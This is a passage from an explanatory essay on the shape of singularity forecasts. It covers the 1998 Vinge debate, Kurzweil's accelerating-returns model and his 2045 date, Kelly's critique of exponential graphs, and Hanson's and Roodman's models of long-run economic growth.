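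Vinge answered that the wall was part of what he had wanted to convey, and he did not adopt the inflexion point. Broderick chose the steepest name in the debate, the Spike, but he thought the process might never end and that there might be "no limits" to what people could discover and do on the far side.

### Friction, square waves and the quantity about to peak

Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, objected that any singularity disappears if one adds "a simple resistive term" to the equation, and that in reality there is always some resistance. Machines break down, power fails, and a small group that got ahead would still have to defend itself against an envious majority.

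The mathematical part of this is easy to check. Take the earlier hyperbola, which starts at 1 and reaches infinity in year 50, and add the brake from the logistic curve:

dA/dt = 0.02A²(1 − A/100)

A no longer becomes infinite. It reaches 10 in year 46 and 99 in year 54, and it never passes 100. But if the ceiling is a million instead of 100, A takes 49 and a half years to reach 100 and then climbs to 990,000 in the next six months. Resistance can therefore remove the infinity and still leave a rise that anyone living through it would call vertical. How steep the rise gets depends on how large A is when resistance starts to slow it, which Benford did not estimate.

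Vinge was interested in what form the resistance would take, and suspected that some supposedly fixed barriers were misconceptions. He agreed that nothing would become infinite, and disagreed only about dependence on the majority, because he expected superhuman minds to build their own infrastructure soon. Benford's objection therefore rules out a literal asymptote but not the change Vinge had predicted.

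Peter McCluskey objected to the word "singularity". He thought the idea helped people who expected steady, linear progress to expect an S-curve instead. But the word's mathematical associations encouraged people with apocalyptic leanings to replace the S-curve with a square wave, a signal that jumps instantly from a low level to a high one. He proposed calling the event "the transcendence" or "the transcension".

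Vinge liked the term "the transcendence" and conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of "singularity". This doesn't quite answer McCluskey's complaint about the square wave, because a square wave never becomes infinite. The problem is that it jumps instantly, so people who expect such a jump have no reason to study what happens on the way up. The complaint still applies to anyone who treats the singularity as a single date.

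Alexander Chislenko, a transhumanist writer, distrusted steep curves for a different reason. He thought people naturally pay most attention to quantities that are "just about to peak", because these are the hottest trends of the moment, and all of history then looks like a preparation for them. He recalled that people first worried about the population explosion, but population growth slowed. They then plotted energy consumption, which also slowed, then the expansion into space, and by 1998 computer memory and speed. As an example of such extrapolation, he described calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

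Chislenko had once found such curves persuasive. In the version that Brin and colleagues reprinted, he describes a graph that his father, a theoretical biologist, drew for him in the early 1970s. It showed how long complex systems took to double in complexity, from the formation of galaxies to modern technology, and the points lay on a straight line that met the axis at 2030. Because the scale was logarithmic and so had no zero, the line did not necessarily mean that the doubling time would reach zero in 2030.

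Vinge accepted the observation about attention but defended the choice of hardware. He argued that powerful computers might plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence, which gave people an objective reason to care more about this curve than about earlier ones. That is a fair answer, since a quantity can be worth watching for reasons other than its recent growth, but Chislenko had partly anticipated it. If engineers could simulate a small insect now, he wrote, a millionfold increase in memory and speed would give them "a lot of very fast insects". Better minds would also need better design methods, and the hardware curve doesn't show when those will arrive.

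### More's surge

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropians, rejected two assumptions he found in Vinge. One was that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI. The other was that everything would then change within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

More answered the first with Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-like mind running faster, while a strongly superhuman mind thinks in better ways. Vinge had pointed out that a dog's mind would probably not reach any human insight even if it ran for a thousand years. More applied this to machines, arguing that people already had human-level minds and had not yet worked out how to make anything smarter. A fast machine might do the thinking of many researchers, but research communities already divided up the work. The machine would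 also have to wait for the results of its experiments.

More's second argument was that a superintelligence would need money, equipment and the cooperation of slower organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. More therefore expected the effects on the world to be continuous even if superintelligence appeared suddenly. He thought large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries, and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

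Vinge replied to the question of speed only by referring back to the comparison with evolution, although he added that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one. He spent more time on the possibility that even human-level AI would never arrive. For that case he proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Exponential growth in hardware would then produce only linear growth in software effectiveness. Vinge did not claim this was true, and he admitted he had no way to measure software effectiveness.

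Vinge said he would bet on the straight line if programmers kept treating large systems as deterministic engineering. If they turned to biological methods, and the most powerful systems were best described "in animal (or at least biological) terms" within ten or fifteen years, he thought the singularity was probably on its way. The most capable AI systems are now neural networks, which developers train instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. By Vinge's test, this is evidence that the singularity is coming, but not that it will take only a month.

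More's second argument has held up better than his first. The first shows that running faster is not the same as being smarter, but its comparison with human researchers is weak, because people can't copy themselves or edit their own brains. John Clark, another member of the mailing list, said that an AI could directly pass on what it had learned, so its physical evolution would be as fast as its cultural evolution. Hanson agreed that this would speed up change and asked by how much. The second argument doesn't depend on how minds improve. Even if intelligence jumped instantly, rebuilding factories and power stations and rewriting laws would still take time, unless the new minds also made that work much quicker.

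### Hanson's one-time jump

Hanson reduced Vinge's case to two claims. The first was that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Hanson replied that goldfish can't think abstractly, while people can, so people should be able to grasp the general nature of a smarter mind. The second, and the one that matters for the shape of growth, was that smarter entities produce even smarter entities faster.

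He said that some people pictured an engineer whose task was to make itself 1% smarter. If the task always stays equally hard, a smarter engineer finishes it sooner each time, and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. If the first improvement takes one year, the second takes 1/1.01 years, the third takes 1/1.01² years, and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 101 years.

Hanson objected that the easiest improvements usually come first, so the task gets harder. Small differences in how quickly it gets harder change the shape of the growth curve. If each 1% improvement is 1% harder than the one before, each takes exactly a year, and the engineer's ability grows exponentially at 1% a year. If each is about 2% harder, the engineer's ability grows linearly.

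His evidence came from ordinary learning. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and further schooling eventually adds less. Factory workers improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen steadily for a century rather than accelerating. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because chips had become harder to design. This matches the case in the example where difficulty rises as fast as ability.

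Hanson then asked what greater intelligence would do to the economy. Being smarter, or thinking faster, reduces the cost of some kinds of production. If this happens once, output jumps once. For example, if smarter machines raised output by half in an economy that grows by 3% a year, the economy would gain about fourteen years of growth at once, then go back to growing by 3% a year.

Hanson allowed one exception, which was that growth rates might rise with the size of the economy. But that process would have been at work for thousands of years, so it gave no reason to expect anything steeper than the acceleration already visible in history. He also expected spurts of growth from easy modifications to minds running on computers, and from workers that could multiply faster than human biology allows.

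The objection's arithmetic is correct for a single jump, but it leaves open whether there would be only one. Vinge's published reply to Hanson dealt only with incomprehensibility. Someone who believes in Good's loop expects each gain to lead to the next, and Hanson's examples are evidence against that only while people remain part of the loop. The students, factory workers and chip engineers in those examples had better tools, but their brains stayed the same. Nobody in 1998 could observe a case in which the designers improved as well.

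### The argument on the mailing list

By September, Vinge had softened his claim about unpredictability enough to satisfy Hanson, who wrote that timing was now the central issue. Most people would accept that superhuman machines might transform the world beyond recognition over a billion years, but Vinge thought it would probably take a few years. Hanson read the comparison with evolution as a claim that the rate of progress rises with processor speed, and he gave two counterexamples. Progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without speeding up progress much.

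The programmer Hal Finney replied in another post, *Singularity*, that Hanson had assumed too simple a relationship (Finney, 1998). Machines could run larger and more detailed simulations as well as faster ones, and they might have little effect until they passed a threshold. In 1998 all the world's computers had much less processing power than all human brains. In a few decades computers would have most of the total, and if their problem-solving methods were as good as people's, the world's ability to solve problems might grow a thousandfold, then a millionfold.

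Hanson replied that even if this were so, capacity would double about every two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge. At that rate, capacity would grow 32-fold in a decade but only about 6% in two months. Finney's argument therefore supports very fast exponential growth, but a transformation within weeks would need some other cause.

In his comment for the symposium, Yudkowsky, then a young writer on AI, divided the singularity into a slow stage that could last a generation and a final stage, when a machine rewrites itself, that could take "a fraction of a second". Hanson quoted an older essay in which Yudkowsky had set out the speed explosion that Chalmers later described, where computing power goes to infinity. Hanson pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how quickly hardware doubled, and he doubted that twice as many researchers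 would halve the doubling time.

Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback, and that an infinite series of such doublings was not justified. He still expected the singularity to arrive between an hour and a year after the first machine with superhuman scientific ability. He based this on his confidence that he could help build such a machine and on what nanotechnology experts had said about fast manufacturing, but neither gives a growth rate. Vinge had already said that he found Yudkowsky's enthusiasm so appealing that he distrusted his own judgement of it.

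Another contributor, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that the loop was already running, since engineers had for years used each generation of chips to design and test the next. The obvious next step was for computers to take over more of the thinking. "But would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential?" he asked. "I don't see why." Sullivan also distinguished the strangeness of change from its speed. He suggested that people might dissolve into a soup of shared thinking abilities that no novelist could write about, while an economist recorded only a modest rise in national income.

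Other comments dealt with limits and methods. The physicist Michael Nielsen observed that even a dominant AI could not send signals faster than light. Sandberg warned that a growth process may change its nature when circumstances change, citing the slowing of population growth. Mitchell Porter proposed modelling the increase of intelligence with explicit assumptions about how hard each gain was and what resources a mind could devote to it. Hanson's example depends on those quantities, and nobody in the debate had figures for them.

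### Hard takeoff, soft takeoff and the horizon

In his posts, Vinge was reluctant to tie the singularity to one curve. He distinguished between no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. On 15 September 1998 he ranked some scenarios by likelihood, though he called the exercise foolish. He put first a very hard takeoff from a network of many small devices, the steepest curve he considered. Second was no singularity, with progress levelling off because programmers failed to manage complexity. Improved human intelligence tied for third with a very gentle takeoff, in which people and machines gradually form one large organism.

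In his 2005 talk, Vinge said a hard takeoff would take "perhaps less than 100 hours" and give no obvious warning. A soft takeoff would last years, and people might disagree about when it had begun and ended. He counted both as singularities.

Hanson gave up trying to get a precise claim from Vinge. In a post headed *Singularity* (1998), he concluded that Vinge meant only "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson said that Vinge's dramatic opinions about dates and speed were not part of this concept, and that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend them. That is slightly harsh, since Vinge had twice offered the comparison with evolution, but he never turned it into a rate. More reached a similar view in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, remarking that Vinge's usage seemed to leave the exact definition open.

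Participants paid less attention to what would happen after the steep part. Porter joked that he had settled the disputed points by flipping a coin, and that change would "continue to *accelerate* forever". Michael Lorrey suggested more seriously that people would see further as they became smarter, so the singularity would keep receding like a horizon and nobody would ever reach it.

Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human might rightly see a horizon. He kept "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one from an embryo to a child, and he doubted that the same person would still be there to look back. But he granted that "horizon" had one advantage: "it implies that change is ongoing".

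## Kurzweil's singularity as exponential growth without a vertical point

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the singularity, dates it to 2045 and often describes it as nearly vertical. But the growth he predicts has no vertical asymptote, and he expects it to continue after 2045. He bases his prediction on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technology improves exponentially or faster because each advance helps produce the next.

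### How the law works

The law of accelerating returns starts from feedback between tools, as when engineers use existing computers to design better ones, which then speed up the next round of design. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) presents this feedback as a feature of evolution in general, both biological and technological. He writes that the first steps of life took billions of years, while major technological changes now take only a few years.

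As computers become better value, companies also invest more in improving them, so the percentage growth rate rises too. In the 1940s the computer industry consisted of a handful of projects. By 2005, when Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, its annual revenue had passed a trillion dollars.

Progress in any single technology still follows an S-curve, and Kurzweil expects a different technology to take over as the old one levels off. In computing he counts five technologies so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth, and in 2001 he expected it to end by 2019. He thought three-dimensional circuits would come next.

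A series of S-curves can add up to an exponential. Suppose each technology improves performance a hundredfold before it levels off, and a successor is ready every ten years. Performance then rises from 1 to 100, 10,000 and a million over three decades. The curve has a flat stretch in every decade, but over a century it looks smooth and exponential. If successors arrive sooner each time, growth becomes faster than exponential, and if one arrives late or brings a smaller gain, growth slows. The law therefore depends on engineers continuing to find good enough successors. They had done so four times in computing, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee a fifth. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose list of historical milestones Kurzweil used, later argued that the overall trend was itself an S-curve.

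### The evidence from 49 machines

Kurzweil's main evidence is a graph of 49 famous calculators and computers from the twentieth century. It shows how many instructions per second each machine could carry out for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. Steady exponential growth would make a straight line on the graph's logarithmic scale, but the line for these machines curves upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

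Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to the data:

log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

Here C is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The formula gives a doubling time of about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2045. Nothing unusual happens to the curve in 2045, and the doubling time does not fall to one month until around 2218.

The graph is good evidence that growth sped up during the century, but weaker evidence for this particular curve. Kurzweil chose well-known machines instead of a systematic sample, and three doubling times fit many curves that bend upwards. For example, if the doubling time fell in a straight line from three years in 1930, the middle of his first period, to one year in 2001, it would be about 2.2 years in 1958, close to his figure for that period. It would reach zero around 2036, when computing power per dollar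 would become infinite. The three doubling times therefore fit a finite-time singularity about as well as a double exponential.

### An equation for a finite world

Kurzweil also gives a simple model of why computing should grow this way. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power:

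V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Together these make W grow at a constant percentage rate, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially on its own schedule:

dW/dt = c₂NV

The percentage growth rate of W is now proportional to N, so it also rises exponentially. W therefore grows as a double exponential, although the essay's solution wrongly has an exponent that rises with the square of time.

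The model stays finite because it assumes that spending, N, follows its own schedule. If N rose in proportion to V instead, dW/dt would be proportional to W², the rule for hyperbolic growth, and W would become infinite on a finite date.

Kurzweil discussed the choice of equation with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec in their *Singularity math trialogue* of 2003. Some of Moravec's equations reached infinity on a finite date. Because the world is finite, Kurzweil preferred a double exponential, which never reaches infinity. A finite world is a sound reason to reject a literal infinity, but it also counts against his equation, which eventually passes every finite limit.

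### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

Kurzweil has defined the singularity in several ways. In 2001 he called it "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", adding that growth rates would remain finite. In *The Singularity Is Near* he described it as a period, and wrote that growth would look vertical to people who had not merged with machines. In a Q&A about the book, he said the singularity would be marked by progress too fast for such people to follow.

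None of these definitions picks out a year, so Kurzweil calculated one by comparing machines with brains:

- He estimates that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Ten billion brains therefore amount to 10²⁶.
- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, or a billion times as much, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶. That equals the capacity of all human brains.
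- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. Each year's new machines will then add 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

He put the singularity at the last of these stages because he thought that equality in the early 2030s would not yet be "a profound expansion of our intelligence". The forecasting project AI Impacts, which reconstructed the argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), found it unclear why a billionfold advantage should be the threshold, since a factor of one or a thousand might also disrupt everything. It suggested that the figure might make sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened.

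AI Impacts also noted that Kurzweil compares one year's new machines with all existing brains, when he should count all existing machines. This matters little if growth is fast, because when output doubles every year, all earlier machines together have only about as much capacity as the latest year's.

The assumed growth rate matters much more. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes 30 doublings, and Kurzweil allows about thirteen years for them, which means one every five months. He says that specialised chips and spare capacity on the internet could raise the starting figure to 10²⁰, which would leave 20 doublings, or one every eight months. In 2005 he said that computing power was doubling about once a year. At that steady rate, the threshold would arrive between the early 2050s and the early 2060s, so the 2045 date depends on growth continuing to speed up.

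All these figures describe hardware. Kurzweil accepts that enough hardware would not by itself produce intelligence, and in 2005 he expected scientists to find the necessary software by working out how the brain operates.

### What he kept and changed in 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil repeated that "singularity" was a metaphor and that rates of change would not become infinite. He still expected the singularity in 2045 and a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, judges try to tell a person from a machine by exchanging text messages with both. Nautilus' review *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* found that his expectations had barely changed in twenty years.

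The size of the predicted change has varied. Smith, a blogger for *The Times of Israel*, quotes Kurzweil as writing in his 2005 book that the singularity would expand human intelligence "by a factor of trillions", and in his 2024 book "millions-fold". In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, Kurzweil speaks of a billionfold gain. He gave the same date, 2045, for all three. Yet a factor of a million takes 20 doublings and a factor of a trillion takes 40, so at one doubling a year they would be reached twenty years apart. He may not have meant exactly the same quantity each time, but the date has been far more stable than the threshold that is supposed to determine it.

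Kurzweil's figures for computing changed as well. He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, and that this power was doubling every sixteen months. His 2001 formula implies a gain of about 220,000 times over the same period, with a doubling time of eleven months by the end. The new book's figures show some acceleration over a longer period. Computing power per dollar had risen about 1.6 trillion times since 1959, which implies that it doubled about every twenty months before 2005. But this acceleration is much weaker than he had predicted, and he describes the trend since 1939 as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth.

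At sixteen months per doubling, growth would reach the 2005 threshold between the late 2050s and the early 2070s, even if Kurzweil's figures for the early 2030s prove correct. The 2045 date requires either that growth speed up again or that the threshold be lower, as it is in the 2024 definition.

### Kelly's moving singularity

Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, thought that Kurzweil's singularity was an illusion created by graphs. In his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium, 2006), he pointed out that an exponential seems to shoot upwards at whatever date the graph ends, so viewers will always think the vertical part is about to begin.

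To see why, suppose a quantity equals 1 in the year 2000 and doubles every two years. One person graphs it in 2020 and another in 2040. Each graph covers the previous twenty years and is 100 millimetres tall.

| Years before the graph ends | Value on the 2020 graph | Value on the 2040 graph | Height on either graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1,024 | 0.1 mm |
| 10 | 32 | 32,768 | 3 mm |
| 4 | 256 | 262,144 | 25 mm |
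| 2 | 512 | 524,288 | 50 mm |
| 0 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 100 mm |

The two curves are identical. Both run almost flat for ten years and then gain half their height in the last two. The year 2020 is at the top of a near-vertical climb on the first graph but on the flat part of the second, a tenth of a millimetre above the bottom. This happens because moving along an exponential only multiplies it by a constant, 2^((t + 20)/2) = 1,024 × 2^(t/2), and fitting the taller curve onto the same paper divides it by 1,024 again. Kelly later added pictures by Philip Winston that extend one curve by ten years at a time, so that each part that had looked vertical becomes part of the flat section.

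The "knee of the curve", where growth supposedly turns from slow to explosive, moves in the same way. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach the knee, and in 2024 he wrote that the sharply steepening part had begun in the early 2020s. An exponential has no knee, but a graph drawn at either time can appear to show one where he placed it.

Kelly also criticised a chart that Kurzweil called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots the time between major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, against how long ago they happened. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line towards the present, where the gap between events shrinks towards zero, so the singularity seemed to be happening already. But the horizontal scale counts years before the present, so its zero point depends on when someone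 draws the chart. Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn one in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

Kelly's rescaling argument is exact only when the doubling time is constant. Under a double exponential, the doubling time changes, so observers could use it to tell different dates apart, but they would still find no vertical point. A hyperbola has a vertical asymptote, which stays at the same date however the graph is scaled.

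Kelly expected the singularity to be a profound change, but he thought that people living through it would not notice a break. He compared it to the origin of language, which must have seemed continuous to the people who were learning to speak. Only their descendants, who already had language, could look back and see a new level.

### Why a threshold can still be real

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and that the singularity is not a single event. He also rejected Drum's extension of the chart, saying that a straight line cannot validly be extended on a logarithmic time axis. But he argued that the same growth has different effects at different levels. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, went from 10,000 to 80,000 connected computers, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later,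 the internet's growth from 10 million to 80 million followed an identical curve on a logarithmic graph but changed the world.

Kurzweil illustrates this in his 2005 book with a parable about lily pads on a lake that double in number every few days. The lake's owner goes on holiday when the pads cover less than 1% of the water, and seven doublings later they cover the whole lake and the fish are dead. The pads kept doubling at the same rate through the last day, and that day matters because the lake has a fixed size.

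Machines surpassing all human intelligence could be a threshold of the same kind. The capacity of human brains hardly changes from year to year, so if machine capacity keeps growing, it must eventually pass human capacity. Redrawing the graph doesn't change when this happens. In the example above, the quantity reaches 1,024 in 2020 on every graph, however flat the curve looks there.

This reply answers Kelly's claim that the singularity is meaningless, but it means that the date has to come from the threshold, since the curve itself doesn't set a date. The choice of threshold therefore has to be justified. The justification is obvious for the edge of the lake and for the point where machines match all human brains, which Kurzweil put in the early 2030s. It is much weaker for the factor of a billion that produced 2045.

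### Growth after 2045 and its limits

Kurzweil expects the merger of people and machines to speed up progress further. He imagines a thousand scientists who think a thousand times faster than people do now, so that each could do a thousand years of work in one year. They would use that time to redesign their own minds. If they came to think a million times faster, they could each do about a century of work in an hour. In 2005 he wrote that by 2100 the machine part of human intelligence would be "trillions of trillions of times" more powerful than an unaided human mind.

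Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. Human and machine intelligence merge in the fifth. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth through the universe and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as densely as possible.

This growth has limits, which Kurzweil takes largely from the physicist Seth Lloyd. Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Reaching that figure would require converting all the matter's mass into energy while somehow preventing an explosion. Kurzweil thinks that 10⁴² operations per second would be possible without producing much heat, and that engineers will eventually get very close to the upper limit. He expected $1,000 to buy 10⁴² calculations per second by 2080. His 2001 formula reaches 10⁵⁰ around 2090, while doubling every year from 10²⁶ in 2045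 would reach it around 2125.

Once each kilogram is close to its limit, further growth requires more matter, and a civilisation can't collect matter faster than it can travel. Kurzweil accepts that, on present knowledge, the speed of light is a limit, and he calls getting around it "highly speculative". If the limit holds, growth must eventually slow to the cubic rate that Bostrom's expanding sphere implies. In 2001 Kurzweil expected the limits of matter and energy to become an issue "within a couple of centuries". He also accepted that exponential growth would end once intelligence had saturated the universe.

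## Hanson's history of growth as a series of faster rates

Unlike Kurzweil, whose forecasts start from computers, Robin Hanson started from the output of the whole human economy. He proposed that output has grown at only a few different rates over the past two million years. Each rate lasted for many generations until a much faster one replaced it, and he calls each of these periods a growth mode. He calculated that if another mode follows, the economy could double every few weeks.

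### Fitting exponentials to two million years

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) uses estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad DeLong, who combined estimates of population and income per person. Because incomes stayed close to subsistence for most of history, DeLong's early output figures are little more than population figures. Hanson replaced the oldest of them with newer estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC, which gave him 54 data points.

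He fitted these with a sum of exponentials:

Y = A₁ × 2^(t/T₁) + A₂ × 2^(t/T₂) + ...

Y is world output, t is time, and each term has its own fixed doubling time T. The slow-growing terms start large and the fast-growing ones start tiny, so each term in turn becomes the largest. Four terms fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%.

One of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious period. It seemed to be there only because the industrial revolution was too gradual for a plain sum. Hanson therefore tried a second version with three terms, combining each new term y with the older economy x by the formula

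Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. The higher a is, the sharper the change from one mode to the next. The best fit set a to 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson suggested that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other. He preferred this version, although its average error of 1.7% was hardly better.

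He gave rounder figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an article for general readers.

| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Doubling time, second version | Doubling time, 2008 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | about 900 years |
| Unexplained term | 58 years | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | about 15 years |

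The two figures for industry differ because in the second version the world is still halfway through the industrial transition. The industrial term overtakes the older economy only in 2020, and growth then keeps speeding up towards one doubling every 6.3 years.

### How the rate can jump while output does not

Suppose an economy doubling every 15 years contains a new sector that makes up a millionth of it and doubles every month. After ten months the new sector is a thousandth of the whole. After fifteen months it is about 3%, and after twenty it is as large as the rest of the economy. Total output rises continuously throughout, but its growth rate goes from under 5% a year to nearly a doubling every month, with most of the change coming in the last half-year. Growth is then exponential again, at the new rate.

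Hanson's history of growth implies a third shape for the singularity. The growth rate jumps, and the fast growth continues steadily until another growth mode replaces it or it reaches some limit. The curve is very steep but has no vertical asymptote. In his comments on Vinge, Hanson had instead described a single jump in the level of output, followed by growth at the old rate.

Hanson suggested that a faster mode may not be able to start until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In the 2008 article he added that most innovations cannot start a new mode, because improving one small part of the economy soon brings diminishing returns. He thought machines that could do most human mental work were the most likely exception. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and factories could produce such machines far faster than people can raise and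 educate children.

A steady growth rate may not last long in calendar time. Past modes lasted roughly seven to ten doublings, and ten two-week doublings take only 20 weeks. Hanson expected that even a mode with a "slow" doubling time of two years would last no more than about forty years, and that the economy would reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades of the change.

If the modes kept coming, the series would end in a vertical line. Suppose each mode lasts ten doublings and is 150 times faster than the one before. The mode after the 20-week one lasts less than a day, the next about nine minutes, and infinitely many of them fit into less than 21 weeks. Hanson called it unreasonable to expect an infinite series of this kind. In a 1999 mailing-list post, he wrote that projecting dozens of ever-faster modes was "presumptuous", but that projecting one or two was probably safe.

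### The arithmetic of the next mode

Hanson estimated the next doubling time by assuming that the next mode would speed up growth by about the same factor as earlier modes had. In the second version of the model, farming grew about 246 times faster than foraging, and industry 144 times faster than farming. He took a third ratio from biology: the largest animal brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years, and foraging grew roughly 150 times faster. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by the three ratios gives 1.3, 2.3 and about 2.1 weeks.

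Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision depends on the choice of model. The plain sum has the extra 58-year term, so it splits the step from farming to industry into two smaller steps of about 15-fold and 4-fold. Its estimates for the next doubling time range from under three weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, in which Hanson announced the first version of the work in June 1998, gave a range of one month to four years.

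The 2008 article uses speedups of 60-fold and 250-fold and concludes that the economy would double in "a week to a month". Dividing the article's own 15-year doubling time for industry by those speedups gives a slower range of three weeks to three months. The 6.3-year doubling time gives 9 to 38 days, which is closer to the published range.

The date is even less certain. By the article's count, the economy doubled nine times under foraging, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry, so by that pattern the next growth mode is already overdue. Brains doubled sixteen times, and if industry lasts for as many doublings, the change should come by around 2075. Hanson later wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the article's published opening was a bit too bold. The opening said that he expected such a change, while his last draft had said only that it might happen.

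### How much three modes can show

Three economic modes give only two ratios between growth rates, and brain size is not a measure of output. Holden Karnofsky points out in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that there is no strong reason why the next change should resemble earlier ones, though he considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess.

Hanson tested the method by fitting it only to data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The second version predicted 22-fold growth, because it put the industrial transition around 2060 instead of 2020. The first result is impressive, but industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so it shows that the model could extend a mode that had already begun, which is much easier than predicting a new one.

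The foraging rate depends almost entirely on two numbers. Growing from 10,000 people to the 4 million alive in 10,000 BC takes 8.6 doublings in 1.99 million years, or one every 230,000 years. If the starting population was 100,000, the doubling time becomes about 370,000 years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that the figure of 10,000 comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of people alive today, not from an estimate of everyone living then. He also found an apparent error in the source for 750,000 BC, whose own figures for land area and population density give 9.65 million people, not half a million. That is more than the population in 10,000 BC, so with the corrected figure there would have been no net growth between those dates.

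Later figures are not much more reliable. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced the standard population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. For the modern period, DeLong (1998) multiplied the growth of income per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four to allow for new kinds of goods, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. In *WEEK 2*, a page for his economic history course, DeLong (2026) calls the long-run record "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses".

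### Roodman's continuous curve

The same record also fits a continuously accelerating curve. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found that in DeLong's data the growth rate rises roughly in line with the size of the economy, as it does in hyperbolic growth. Hanson had also tried a hyperbola, but his best one reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, far worse than his exponentials.

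David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a more careful version, which he explains for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). His equation for world output Y is, in outline,

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shocks

Here s measures how strongly output feeds back into growth, and δ allows for steady decay or growth from other causes. Without δ and the shocks, the equation has the same form as von Foerster's population equation. Output can reach infinity in finite time if B is above zero, while a B of zero gives exponential growth.

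The shocks stand for events such as plagues and wars, and their effects last because a society that loses a third of its people also loses some of its capacity to grow. Because of the shocks, the model assigns probabilities to a range of values for the next observation, given any level of output. Roodman chose the constants that made the actual sequence most likely. His data run from 10,000 BC, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, to 2019, when output was $73.6 trillion.

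Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and then simulated 10,000 histories from the starting point. Output reached infinity thousands of years ago in some and still had not by the year 5000 in others, but actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When the model started from 2019, the median date of infinity was 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance of never reaching it was about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

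That tiny probability assumes that the equation is right. The median date ranged from 2041 to 2060 with other choices of data, and fitting population instead of output put it in 2175. Roodman did not expect infinite output. The equation ignores the time new ideas take to spread, and when he added natural resources that the economy used up, a simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He took the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable and might speed up greatly or crash.

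### Steps or continuous acceleration

Hanson's smaller errors don't settle which description is better, because his models have eight adjustable numbers and Roodman's has four. Hanson also noted that his remaining errors came in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years. If a model captures everything except random noise, its errors should not follow a pattern.

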